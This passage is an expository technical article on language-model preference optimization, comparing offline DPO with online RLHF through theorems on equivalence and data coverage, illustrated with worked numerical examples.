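# Offline and Online Preference Optimization: Why the Theoretical Results Disagree

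## Preference learning from fixed data and from new samples

In preference optimization, a stage of language model training, developers have people or another model choose between two responses to the same prompt. They then train the language model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. Offline methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, use a fixed set of these comparisons. Online methods also draw new responses from the model during training and score them. The best-known online method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers usually run with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Researchers disagree about whether the new samples improve the result, and have proved theorems supporting both positions.

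### Comparisons and the reward behind them

A language model builds a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, but the theory mostly treats the whole response as a single choice. For each prompt x, the model is then a probability distribution π(y|x) over possible responses y, called a policy. The set of responses is finite but far too large to list. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, defend treating the response as a single choice because the model's choice of tokens is the only source of randomness, and each token is simply added to the text.

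Preference training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which is typically a model that has gone through pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Each record in the preference data holds a prompt, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a recipe in which both responses come from π_ref, but notes that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from other models. If the model behind a dataset is unavailable, the paper's method first trains a substitute for π_ref on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the data.

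Nearly all of the theory assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every response a true reward r*(x, y), which nobody observes, and sets the probability that a labeler prefers y1 to y2 at

P(y1 ≻ y2 | x) = σ(r*(x, y1) − r*(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The labeler is equally likely to choose either response when their rewards are equal, and chooses the better one two times in three when its reward is higher by ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive this logistic formula from models of discrete choice, which earlier researchers used to study topics such as how people choose a mode of transport. In the derivation, the labeler perceives each response's reward plus random noise and picks the response with the larger sum. The formula holds if the noise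 terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution.

This formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change any probability, so even unlimited comparisons determine r* only up to a constant for each prompt.

The formula also rules out cycles, which pooled data can contain. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three raters, each of whom ranks responses 1, 2 and 3 consistently. Their orders, from best to worst, are 3, 1, 2; 2, 3, 1; and 1, 2, 3. In the pooled data, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each two-thirds of the time. No assignment of rewards produces that pattern. Song and colleagues assume that such cases do not occur. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call the Bradley-Terry assumption unreasonable for data pooled across raters but adopt it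 for most of their analysis.

Training does not aim at reward alone. The standard objective is

J(π) = E_x [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} r*(x, y) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ].

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. Researchers call this version the reverse KL because the policy being trained comes first. The coefficient β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π_ref. Without the penalty, the best policy would give the highest-reward response every time. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty to keep the policy near responses on which a learned reward is accurate and to preserve variety.

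### From the objective to DPO

The policy that maximizes J has an exact formula, which researchers knew before DPO. Take one prompt and drop x from the notation. Define

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r*(y)/β) and π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r*(y)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking the logarithm of the second definition and rearranging it gives the reward in terms of π*:

r*(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

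Now substitute this expression for r* in J. The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π* is the unique optimum, its value is β log Z, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*). The probabilities under π* are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by exp(r*/β) and then rescaled to sum to one. Here π ranges over all distributions, including ones that a given neural network may be unable to represent.

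This formula is not yet a training method, because r* is unknown and Z is a sum over every possible response. DPO avoids both obstacles by working with pairs. Write the reward of y_w and the reward of y_l in terms of π*, and subtract:

r*(y_w) − r*(y_l) = β log(π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)).

The term β log Z is the same for every response to the prompt, so it appears in both rewards and the subtraction removes it. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only this difference. Human choice probabilities therefore depend on π* and π_ref alone. The last step replaces the unknown π* with the model in training, π_θ, and picks the parameters θ that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. That means minimizing

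L_DPO(θ) = −E_{(x, y_w, y_l)} log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ),

where the average runs over the dataset.

This is an ordinary classification loss. The quantity β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) acts as a reward, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight that depends on how wrong the model currently is. The weight is close to one when the implicit reward puts the rejected response far ahead, and close to zero when it puts the preferred response far ahead. In their experiments, a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

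Rafailov and colleagues prove that if π_ref gives every response a positive probability, then every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, is the implicit reward of exactly one policy. The proof does not establish whether a particular set of comparisons will identify the right policy. Zeng and colleagues attribute the practical gap between DPO and RLHF to the step that replaces π* with π_θ. A freely trained π_θ need not be optimal for any reward model that could have been fitted, so the DPO loss can have minimizers that RLHF would not produce.

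### Two-stage RLHF

In the first stage of the older method, developers fit a separate reward model r̂ to the comparisons. They use the same logistic loss, with the difference r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) in place of the difference in implicit rewards. The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number.

The second stage replaces r* with r̂ in the objective J and searches for the policy that maximizes it. A response is a discrete sequence sampled from the model, so we cannot simply differentiate through it, and this stage uses reinforcement learning instead. In PPO, the current policy writes a response to a prompt, and the response receives the score r̂(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). An auxiliary network, the critic, predicts this score from the text so far. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that did better than the critic predicted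 and lowers the probability of those that did worse. A clipping rule limits how much each update can gain from changing a token's probability. The updated policy writes the next batch of responses, while r̂ usually stays the same.

This takes a lot of compute and memory, because the developer has to generate text throughout training and keep a reward model and a critic loaded alongside the policy and the reference model. DPO doesn't need a reward model or a critic, and it doesn't require generating text during training.

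The score in this loop contains the same log-ratio as the DPO loss, but PPO averages it over responses newly sampled from the policy π, while DPO evaluates it on the responses in the dataset. PPO's average estimates the reverse KL, which is an expectation under π and therefore requires samples from π to evaluate. Song and colleagues build their theory on this requirement. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), would require only samples from π_ref.

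### One prompt, three responses

A simple example that can be computed by hand has one prompt, three possible responses (A, B and C) and β = 1. The reference policy slightly favors A, the true reward is highest for B, and C has a low probability under the reference policy and a low reward.

| Response | π_ref | r* | π_ref × exp(r*) | π* | ln(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.377 | −0.281 |
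| B | 0.4 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | 0.800 | 0.604 | 0.412 |
| C | 0.1 | −ln 4 ≈ −1.386 | 0.025 | 0.019 | −1.668 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 1.325, and dividing by Z gives the optimal policy, about (0.377, 0.604, 0.019). Its value is J(π*) = ln 1.325 ≈ 0.281, compared with 0.139 for the untrained reference policy. A policy that always answers B gets the highest possible reward, 0.693, but a penalty of ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.916 reduces its value to −0.223, below that of the reference policy. Halving β to 0.5 weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the optimum shifts to about (0.237, 0.760, 0.003).

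Now suppose labelers compare all three pairs an unlimited number of times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B beats A in 2/3 of the comparisons, A beats C in 4/5, and B beats C in 8/9. Consider one pair, where one response wins with probability p, and let u be that response's implicit reward minus the other's. The average DPO loss on the pair is −p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u). Its derivative in u is σ(u) − p, so the loss is smallest when σ(u) = p, that is, when the difference in implicit reward equals the difference in true reward.

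For B and A this condition is ln(π(B)/0.4) − ln(π(A)/0.5) = ln 2, or π(B) = 1.6 π(A). For C and A the lead is −ln 4, which gives π(C) = 0.05 π(A). B then leads C by ln 8, as required, so one policy minimizes the loss on all three pairs. Since the probabilities sum to one, 2.65 π(A) = 1, and DPO recovers the same optimum as before, (0.377, 0.604, 0.019). Its implicit rewards, in the last column of the table, are the true rewards minus 0.281 each. That offset is ln Z, which cannot be determined from comparisons and is not needed to find the policy.

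Two-stage RLHF gives the same policy in this case. With unlimited comparisons, r̂ equals r* up to a constant, so maximizing J exactly with r̂ in place of r* gives π*. This agreement depends on strong assumptions: unlimited labels on every pair, an unrestricted policy, and exact optimization.

### What "online" refers to

The word covers four separate things in this literature, and training methods combine them differently.

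The simplest way to collect new samples is to draw them from the current policy. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two mismatches that arise without this. The responses in a fixed dataset may come from a model other than π_ref, and the policy drifts away from π_ref as it trains. New samples keep the training responses close to what the model currently writes. In the example, π_ref produces C once in ten responses and the optimal policy about once in 53, so a method that samples from its own policy collects fewer examples of C as training proceeds, while the share of C in a fixed dataset stays the same.

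A method can also use those samples to estimate the KL penalty. At the optimal policy in the example, the log-ratios for A, B and C are −0.281, 0.412 and −1.668. Weighting them by that policy's frequencies gives 0.111, the correct reverse KL. Weighting them by the frequencies of π_ref gives −0.143, which is the negative of the forward KL and not an estimate of the penalty. Song and colleagues' hybrid method fits the comparisons offline, as DPO does, and draws new responses only to compute the penalty, without labeling them.

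A fresh label is a new preference judgment from the true source, whether a human or a fixed judge, on a newly sampled pair. An imputed label comes from a reward model trained on the original data. If that model, r̂, wrongly ranks C above B, ten thousand imputed labels on this pair will repeat the mistake, whereas ten thousand fresh labels would show B winning about eight times in nine. Swamy and colleagues generalize this argument using the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that sampling from the policy and scoring the samples with r̂ cannot add any information about human preferences to what the original comparisons contained.

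Finally, a method can explore, which means choosing responses for the information their labels would provide. Collecting new labels does not guarantee exploration. In the example, fewer than 4 percent of response pairs drawn from the optimal policy include C, so sampling from a policy close to the optimum adds little information about C, even if the labeler is honest. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposes an algorithm that addresses this with two policies. The main policy is the best one under the current reward estimate. A second policy, the "enhancer", produces responses whose rewards are most uncertain relative to those of the main policy, within a limit on how far it may move from that policy. Labelers compare pairs made of one response from each policy, and the algorithm updates the reward estimate with the new labels before starting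 the next batch. If the existing data are diverse enough, π_ref can serve as the second policy and no exploration is necessary.

PPO-based RLHF samples responses from the current policy and uses them to estimate the KL penalty. It labels these responses with r̂, a reward model fitted to the original comparisons, rather than collecting new preference labels. It also does not choose responses in order to learn about them.

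Online DPO applies the DPO loss to newly sampled pairs. In the version with a reward model that Swamy and colleagues test, the policy generates 25 responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on the original comparisons ranks them. The top and bottom responses become the preferred and rejected ones, so the labels are again imputed. The ranking follows estimated reward and ignores uncertainty, and nobody checks it against a new judgment, so picking its extremes is not exploration. Online DPO also doesn't estimate the KL penalty separately. The reference policy enters only through the log-ratios of the selected pair, and in these tests the reference is whichever policy generated the samples, which need not be the original π_ref.

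Online DPO can replace the reward model with a live judge that labels responses during training. At each training step in the method of Guo and colleagues, the current policy writes two responses, a large language model picks the better one, and the policy takes one DPO step. They query the judge with the responses in both orders to cancel any position bias. The method holds the sampled pair and its label fixed when computing the gradient, so it has no separate KL estimate, and it does not deliberately explore when sampling. Each label is a new judgment of the current policy's responses, but it reflects only that judge's preferences. The judge was a much larger model than the one being trained, while the offline runs used human comparisons collected beforehand. The online and offline runs therefore differ in the source of their labels as well as in their sampling.

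| Method | Samples from current or recent policy | KL penalty estimated on those samples | Fresh labels | Samples chosen to explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | no | no | no | no |
| PPO-based RLHF | yes | yes | no | no |
| Online DPO, reward model | yes | no | no | no |
| Online DPO, live judge | yes | no | yes | no |

Papers use different columns of this table to separate online from offline methods. Song and colleagues call PPO with a fixed reward model an online method because the policy generates text throughout training. Xiong and colleagues call the same procedure "offline PPO" because it optimizes against a fixed reward model and collects no new preferences. Their use of "online" is closer to the weekly rounds in which, they report, Anthropic and Meta sent updated models to crowdworkers for new comparisons. Guo and colleagues count feedback as online whenever something,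 including a reward model, can score the current policy's responses. They add that a reward model trained on another model's responses has its own distribution mismatch. A theorem about online training in one paper can therefore concern a procedure that another paper calls offline.

Swamy and colleagues prove that under idealized assumptions DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimal policies, regardless of how many comparisons the data contains or which responses it covers. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs data covering much more of the response space than RLHF does to guarantee a good policy. Neither method has won consistently in experiments. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's summaries were preferred to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a dialogue comparison in which PPO won 42 percent of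 the time, DPO won 30 percent, and the rest were ties.

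## When offline and online training provably reach the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove two equivalence theorems, one without the reference policy and one that includes it but requires an extra assumption. In both, the online method is two-stage RLHF without fresh labels.

### The theorem without a reference policy

The simpler theorem sets β = 1 and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, H(π), the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own samples. This bonus has the same effect as penalizing moves away from a uniform policy. The offline method is then DPO without the π_ref terms. It treats log π(y|x) as the reward and picks the policy that makes the recorded choices most likely.

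The theorem assumes that the reward and policy classes are isomorphic, meaning the reward model can express exactly the functions that the policy can express as log π(y|x). It also assumes exact optimization, so every stage finds a true optimum. It does not require the data to cover any particular responses. It also does not require the Bradley-Terry model to be correct, because both methods fit that model and an error in it affects both in the same way.

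The proof starts with the fitting stage. The reward model and the policy maximize the same likelihood over the same set of functions, so they have the same maximizers. One network outputs a score and the other outputs token probabilities, but this doesn't change the best fit because maximum likelihood is invariant to reparameterization. For example, estimating a coin's probability of heads by maximum likelihood gives the same fitted distribution as estimating its log-odds.

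The reinforcement learning stage comes next. For a learned reward r̂, define P(y) = exp(r̂(y))/Z, where Z = Σ_y exp(r̂(y)). Then

E_{y∼π} r̂(y) + H(π) = log Z − KL(π ‖ P).

Maximizing the left side therefore means finding the policy in the class that is closest to P in reverse KL, which is called a projection. Because the classes match, r̂ is the log-probability of some policy π̂ that the offline method could have found. So exp(r̂) = π̂, which means Z = 1 and P = π̂. Since π̂ is already in the class, the projection leaves it unchanged, and reinforcement learning returns the same policy as offline training.

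Building the reward model from a copy of the language model makes the two classes similar but not necessarily equal. A layer that maps the whole response to one score may not represent the same functions as a sum of token log-probabilities.

### Adding the reference policy

DPO's implicit reward at β = 1 is log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), but Swamy and colleagues define the matching classes through log π(y|x) alone. With a restricted network, DPO and the reward model may therefore be optimized over different sets of functions. To address this, the second theorem adds a realizability assumption that the policy class contains two policies, the one that maximizes the likelihood over all possible policies with the π_ref terms and the one that does so without them. These policies are the best fits to the dataset at hand and may differ from the true optimal policy π*.

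Let π_mle be a policy that maximizes the DPO likelihood with the π_ref terms removed. The policy proportional to π_ref(y) π_mle(y) has a log-ratio to π_ref equal to log π_mle(y) plus a constant. The constant cancels in every comparison, so this policy maximizes the full DPO likelihood. Two-stage RLHF learns the reward r̂(y) = log π_mle(y), and its optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)), which is the same policy.

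This assumption can fail with finite data. Suppose a prompt has one pair of responses and one label. The likelihood keeps rising as the reward gap between y_w and y_l grows, so no finite reward maximizes it. A language model gives every response a positive probability, so it can approach an infinite gap but never reach one. Bounding the network's parameters would give the likelihood a maximum within the class, but there would still be no unrestricted maximizer. Swamy and colleagues' claim that the equality holds for any number of comparisons is therefore safer for the theorem without a reference policy, which requires only that maximizers exist within the class.

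The two methods must also use the same β. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, halving β changed the optimal policy, so DPO with β = 1 and two-stage RLHF with β = 0.5 would reach different policies from the same comparisons.

### Equal sets of optima

The original theorems treat each method as having one optimal policy. In a later version, submitted to ICLR 2026, Swamy and colleagues state the equality for the full set of optimal policies. This matters because a dataset usually leaves many policies tied for optimal.

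If labelers in the three-response example compare only A and B, any policy with π(B) = 1.6 π(A) minimizes DPO's loss, regardless of the probability it gives C. Two-stage RLHF learns that B's reward exceeds A's by ln 2, but the data don't constrain C's reward. Each possible reward for C leads to a different policy, and together these policies form the same set that DPO allows. All of them fit the data perfectly, but their values of J differ. The policy with the highest possible J, 0.281, gives C a probability of 0.019, while another policy in the set gives C a probability of 0.9 and has a J of about −2.97.

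If the policy is unrestricted, there is only one optimum when a chain of comparisons connects every response to every other. No real dataset comes close to this for a language model, and nearly all possible responses are in C's position. The optimum a training run reaches then depends on the starting point, the architecture, the learning rate and when training stops, none of which appears in the theorems. Two methods can therefore share a set of optima and still reach policies of very different quality. Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO beat offline DPO in closely matched experiments, which need not contradict their theory, although they describe it as doing so.

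### What imputed labels can add

Swamy and colleagues' argument from the data processing inequality does not require matching classes. Human preferences generate the recorded comparisons, the comparisons determine r̂, and r̂ produces the imputed labels. The inequality applies because each step depends on human preferences only through the step before it. The reward model also starts with whatever the base model learned in pretraining, but offline methods start from the same base model.

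For example, suppose B beats A in seven of ten comparisons. The fitted reward difference is ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847, while the true difference is 0.693. A million labels drawn at random according to r̂ would favor B about 70 percent of the time, and fitting a model to them would again give a difference of about 0.847. If each imputed label instead goes to the response with the higher score, as in the reward-model version of online DPO, B wins every time and the labels no longer show how close the comparison was.

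This rules out one explanation for the success of online training, that scoring new samples with r̂ gives new information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues point out that, once r̂ is known, dynamic programming could in principle compute the optimal policy without sampling, by working backward from complete responses. For a language model, that computation would be infeasible because it would have to consider every possible response.

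Sampling can still help with computation, because the inequality limits what a learner with unlimited computing power could extract from the data, and a real learner may extract much less. Swamy and colleagues compare redundant samples to extra filled-in squares in a Sudoku puzzle, which make the solution easier to find even if the original squares already determine it.

Inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, is another possible source of improvement. A reward model and a policy can learn different things from the same comparisons, even if each could represent what the other learned. Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind, in which the reward may be simpler to learn than the policy.

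Fresh labels fall outside the argument altogether, and so does a reward model trained on additional comparisons that the offline method never received.

Swamy and colleagues show that if SPIN's logistic loss is replaced with a linear one, the policy's own samples have no effect on the average update. SPIN trains on example answers, treating each example as the preferred response and a sample from the current policy as the rejected one. With the linear loss, the sample's average contribution to the gradient is the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over y drawn from π. This is always zero because the probabilities sum to one for any parameters. The expected update is therefore identical to supervised fine-tuning on the examples. Unlike the theorems about preferences, this result needs no assumption about the model classes.

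### Unlimited comparisons

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study the case where both methods have unlimited comparisons drawn from π_ref and optimize exactly. They evaluate each resulting policy by its value under the true reward, J(π).

Shi and colleagues' Proposition 1 covers the case in which the reward class contains r* and the policy class contains π*. Both methods then reach π*, as they did in the three-response example, and so achieve the best possible value. This result relies heavily on the assumption of unlimited pairs sampled from π_ref, which eventually include every pair of responses that π_ref can produce and so remove the ties that finite data leave. The result concerns only the final policy, and Shi and colleagues note that the methods may take different paths to it and converge at different speeds.

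Under Proposition 6, RLHF and DPO reach the same policy even when the reward class does not contain the true reward and the policy class does not contain the optimal policy. The proposition assumes that the reward model can express exactly the functions β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) defined by policies in the class, up to a constant for each prompt. These functions are DPO's implicit rewards, so both methods fit the same functions to the same data and learn the same reward. The policy that DPO returns is already optimal for that reward, so the second stage of RLHF returns the same policy. Because this definition of matching classes includes π_ref, Shi and colleagues do not need the realizability assumption in Swamy and colleagues' second theorem.

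The two methods can reach the same policy and still miss the best one. In the three-response example, suppose neither network can distinguish A from C, so each must give them the same reward. With pairs drawn from π_ref, the best fit puts B ahead of both by ln(19/8) ≈ 0.865, a compromise between its true leads of 0.693 over A and 2.079 over C. DPO and RLHF both return about (0.323, 0.613, 0.065), with a value of 0.2435. The best policy this network can represent has a value of 0.2439, and π* has a value of 0.281. The small shortfall from 0.2439 arises because the fit weights each comparison by how often π_ref produces it, not by how much it affects J. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO with fresh labels can do better than both methods in this setting, because new samples change those weights.

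Developers don't always use matching reward and policy classes. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 OpenAI system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Neither proposition guarantees equality for such a pair unless both models can represent the truth. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), likewise concludes that how DPO compares with two-stage RLHF depends on the expressiveness of the models, the available data and misspecification.

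### Does the equivalence need a good reference policy?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence has a hidden condition. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, let

δ_π = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x).

This is positive when the policy is more likely to write the preferred response. The formula for the RLHF optimum gives

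δ_π* = δ_ref + (r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l))/β,

where δ_ref is the same quantity for π_ref. If the reference policy strongly favors the rejected response, δ_π* can be negative even though the preferred response has the higher reward. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if δ_π* is positive for every pair in the data.

A case with two responses is enough to test this. Let π_ref give A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, let B's reward be higher by ln 2, and set β = 1. Labelers prefer B two times in three. The RLHF optimum is proportional to (0.8, 0.2 × 2), or (2/3, 1/3), so it ranks A first and violates the condition. With unlimited comparisons, DPO's loss is smallest when the implicit reward difference equals the true one:

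ln(π(B)/π(A)) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 2.

This gives π(B)/π(A) = 1/2, the same policy. The calculation works for any reference policy that gives both responses a positive probability. DPO's optimal log-ratio is δ_ref plus the reward difference divided by β, just as in RLHF, and its sign makes no difference. Yang and colleagues use this formula for DPO's optimum in a later proof.

Yang and colleagues' theorem goes wrong because the two halves of its proof use different labels. They use the true preference probabilities to show that the methods agree when the condition holds. To show that the methods disagree when it fails, they start at the RLHF optimum, raise δ for one pair and find that the DPO loss falls, but they include only comparisons that y_w won. In the example, raising B's log-odds by ln 2 lowers the loss on comparisons that B won from 0.405 to 0.223, but raises the loss on those that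 A won from 1.099 to 1.609. Since A wins a third of the time, the average loss rises from 0.637 to 0.685.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of δ_π*. They argue that the DPO loss on a recorded pair always falls as δ grows, so the optimal δ is infinite under DPO but finite under RLHF. This is true when each pair has a single label, whether or not their condition holds. The comparison is also uneven, because it gives RLHF the true reward and DPO only the recorded labels. If RLHF instead used a reward model fitted to those labels, the reward difference would grow without limit, and so would δ for the RLHF policy.

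Yang and colleagues also raise a concern about training speed. The weight on each pair in the DPO gradient is σ(−β(δ_π − δ_ref)), which starts at one half and shrinks as the policy moves toward the preferred response. With β = 0.1 and δ_ref = −46.69, the weight would be below 1 percent by the time the policy gave the two responses equal probability. Progress on such pairs could be very slow, and they argue that policies can get stuck while still favoring the rejected response. But when their condition fails, the optimal policy for unlimited comparisons also favors the rejected response, so a policy that does so has not necessarily departed from RLHF.

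Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF also favors the rejected response in these cases, but they regard this as the correct result of a stated trade-off, which the developer can change by adjusting β or improving the reward model. They argue that the DPO loss, by contrast, can keep falling without any sign that the policy still ranks responses wrongly. This warning is useful because the DPO loss depends only on how far δ_π has moved from δ_ref. However, a developer cannot tell the ranking from the value of J either, and β has the same effect in both methods. In the two-response example, both methods rank B first whenever β is below 0.5.

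Yang and colleagues report that the condition fails for 45.5 percent of the preference pairs they tested with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while δ_ref had a standard deviation of 46.69. These figures use the probability of the whole response, which generally falls with every added token. A preferred response that is much longer than the rejected one will often be less probable even under a good policy, so a negative δ is weak evidence of misalignment.

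Yang and colleagues propose a remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), which adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for ranking preferred responses first. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with an extra margin. They tested CPO by fine-tuning the reference policy on rejected responses from part of the dataset, to make it worse, and then training on the rest. When they used 20 percent of the data to worsen the reference policy, CPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by a language model, compared with 17.2 percent for DPO. With 40 percent, these rates were 24.3 and 16.0 percent. CPO clearly helped when the reference policy was poor, but the experiment cannot show that DPO departs from two-stage RLHF, because they did not run two-stage RLHF from the same reference policies.

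The remaining disagreement is about what alignment should mean. The standard objective accepts a policy that ranks some preferred responses second if ranking them first would move it too far from π_ref. Yang and colleagues want the policy to rank preferred responses first even then. A developer who agrees with them would need to change the objective or lower β for both two-stage RLHF and DPO.

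## How much of the response space the data must cover

Policies that fit the same comparisons can differ greatly in J. Song and colleagues therefore ask how much of the response space the data must cover before a good fit guarantees a good policy. They prove that DPO needs much more coverage than two-stage RLHF, which seems to contradict the equivalence theorems.

### Three definitions of coverage

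Let μ(y|x) be the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. Coverage conditions limit the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), which compares how often a policy produces a response with how often that response appears in the data. When the ratio is 50, an error in the learned reward for that response counts 50 times as much under the policy as it did during fitting. The three standard conditions differ in which policies the limit applies to.

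| Condition | Requirement | Constant in the three-response example |
|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | π/μ ≤ C_glo at every x and y, for every policy π | 10 |
| Local coverage | π/μ ≤ C_loc(K) at every x and y, for every π with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ K | 3.3 for K = 0.2 |
| Single-policy coverage | π*/μ ≤ C* at every x and y | 1.5 |

The last column sets μ equal to π_ref, as Song and colleagues do in their theorems, and allows every policy. A policy that always answers C has a ratio of 1/0.1 = 10. Policies within a reverse KL of 0.2 can raise C's probability only to about 0.33, so their largest ratio is 3.3. The optimal policy's largest ratio is 0.604/0.4 ≈ 1.5, for B.

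If π_ref gives some response zero probability, global coverage fails, because some other policy gives it positive probability. The other two conditions can still hold, because π* and every policy with a finite reverse KL also give that response zero probability (taking 0/0 = 0). All three conditions require the data to include every response that has positive probability under π_ref. π* also gives each of these responses positive probability, so omitting one makes even the single-policy ratio infinite.

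### The separation theorems

Song and colleagues assume that both methods learn the reward accurately on the responses that π_ref writes. For a learned reward r̂ and a small number ε, they require

E_{x, y∼π_ref} [ (r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))² ] ≤ ε.

In two-stage RLHF, r̂ is the separate reward model, while in DPO it is the implicit reward plus a constant for each prompt. Comparisons cannot determine that constant, so the assumption is generous to DPO. This strengthens the negative result, because DPO can fail even when the assumption holds.

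Proposition 4.1 states that if global coverage fails, some policy meets the standard and has J = −∞. The proof uses three responses, y1, y2 and y3, where π_ref and π* both give y3 zero probability. It constructs a new policy by multiplying π*'s probabilities for y1 and y2 by exp(−√ε/β) and giving the remaining probability to y3. Both implicit rewards fall by √ε, so the mean squared error is exactly ε. With β = 1 and ε = 0.0001, y3 receives about 1 percent, which is enough to make the reverse KL infinite because π_ref gives y3 zero probability.

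*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) questions whether DPO could output such a policy. The policy does minimize the DPO loss. Its probabilities for y1 and y2 have the same ratio as under π*, so it predicts every comparison between them correctly, and unlimited comparisons would not rule it out. But the proposition shows only that this minimizer exists, not that training from π_ref would reach it.

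Song and colleagues prove a similar failure for identity preference optimization (IPO), an offline method that replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. They conjecture that other offline methods of this kind fail the same way.

Their positive results are Theorem 4.1 for DPO and Theorem 4.2 for two-stage RLHF:

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) = O(C_glo √ε),

J(π*) − J(π_RLHF) = O(C_loc(K) √ε), with K = 2R′/β.

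The second theorem also requires the reward model's output to stay between −R′ and R′. Local coverage is never harder to satisfy than global coverage, so the guarantee for RLHF is never worse than the one for DPO and can be much better.

Both proofs follow the same steps. The trained policy π̂ is optimal for its own learned reward r̂, so it can lose to π* only where r̂ is wrong. This gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_{y∼π*}[r*(y) − r̂(y)] − E_{y∼π̂}[r*(y) − r̂(y)].

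The assumption limits the error on samples from π_ref, while the inequality involves samples from π* and π̂. Coverage connects the two by limiting how much more likely a response is under π* and π̂ than under π_ref. For DPO, this limit has to hold for every policy, because nothing is known about where π̂ puts its probability. For RLHF, it only has to hold for policies within a certain reverse KL of π_ref, because π̂ is known to be one of them.

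Gopalan and colleagues object that global coverage is not sufficient either. In their example, π_ref is uniform over three responses, so C_glo = 3, yet DPO lowers the probability of the best response. The policy has one adjustable parameter and cannot represent the true reward, and nearly all the comparisons involve the same pair of responses. The average error ε is therefore large, which makes a bound proportional to √ε weak. The example is compatible with Theorem 4.1, but it shows that DPO can fail despite global coverage when the model fits badly.

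### Why the bound on the reward matters

The limit on RLHF's reverse KL comes from the formula for its optimal policy. For any response,

π_RLHF(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z.

If r̂ stays between −R′ and R′, the numerator is at most exp(R′/β). Z is an average of exp(r̂/β) over samples from π_ref, so it is at least exp(−R′/β). The ratio is therefore at most exp(2R′/β) for every response. The reverse KL is an average of the ratio's logarithm, so it is at most 2R′/β. Song and colleagues prove this bound in Lemma 4.1 with a slightly different argument.

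DPO has no corresponding limit. Its implicit reward can grow without bound when π_ref gives a response very little probability. The loss restrains this growth only for responses in the data.

Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would also fail on the same three responses if its reward model were unbounded, because the RLHF policy puts all its probability on y3 as r̂(y3) goes to infinity. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards during reinforcement learning, while DPO has no natural step for doing so.

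This is a reasonable description of common practice, but it implies that the advantage comes from the bound and not from online sampling alone. Song and colleagues also prove that DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if it considered only policies with a reverse KL of at most 2R′/β. Enforcing that bound in practice requires new samples. This idea led to their hybrid method, HyPO.

### When labelers compare only A and B

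Suppose again that labelers compare only A and B in the three-response example. DPO can then give C any probability as long as π(B) = 1.6 π(A). The policy (0.05, 0.08, 0.87) fits the data perfectly, but it gives C, the worst response, 87 percent of the time and has a value of about −2.79.

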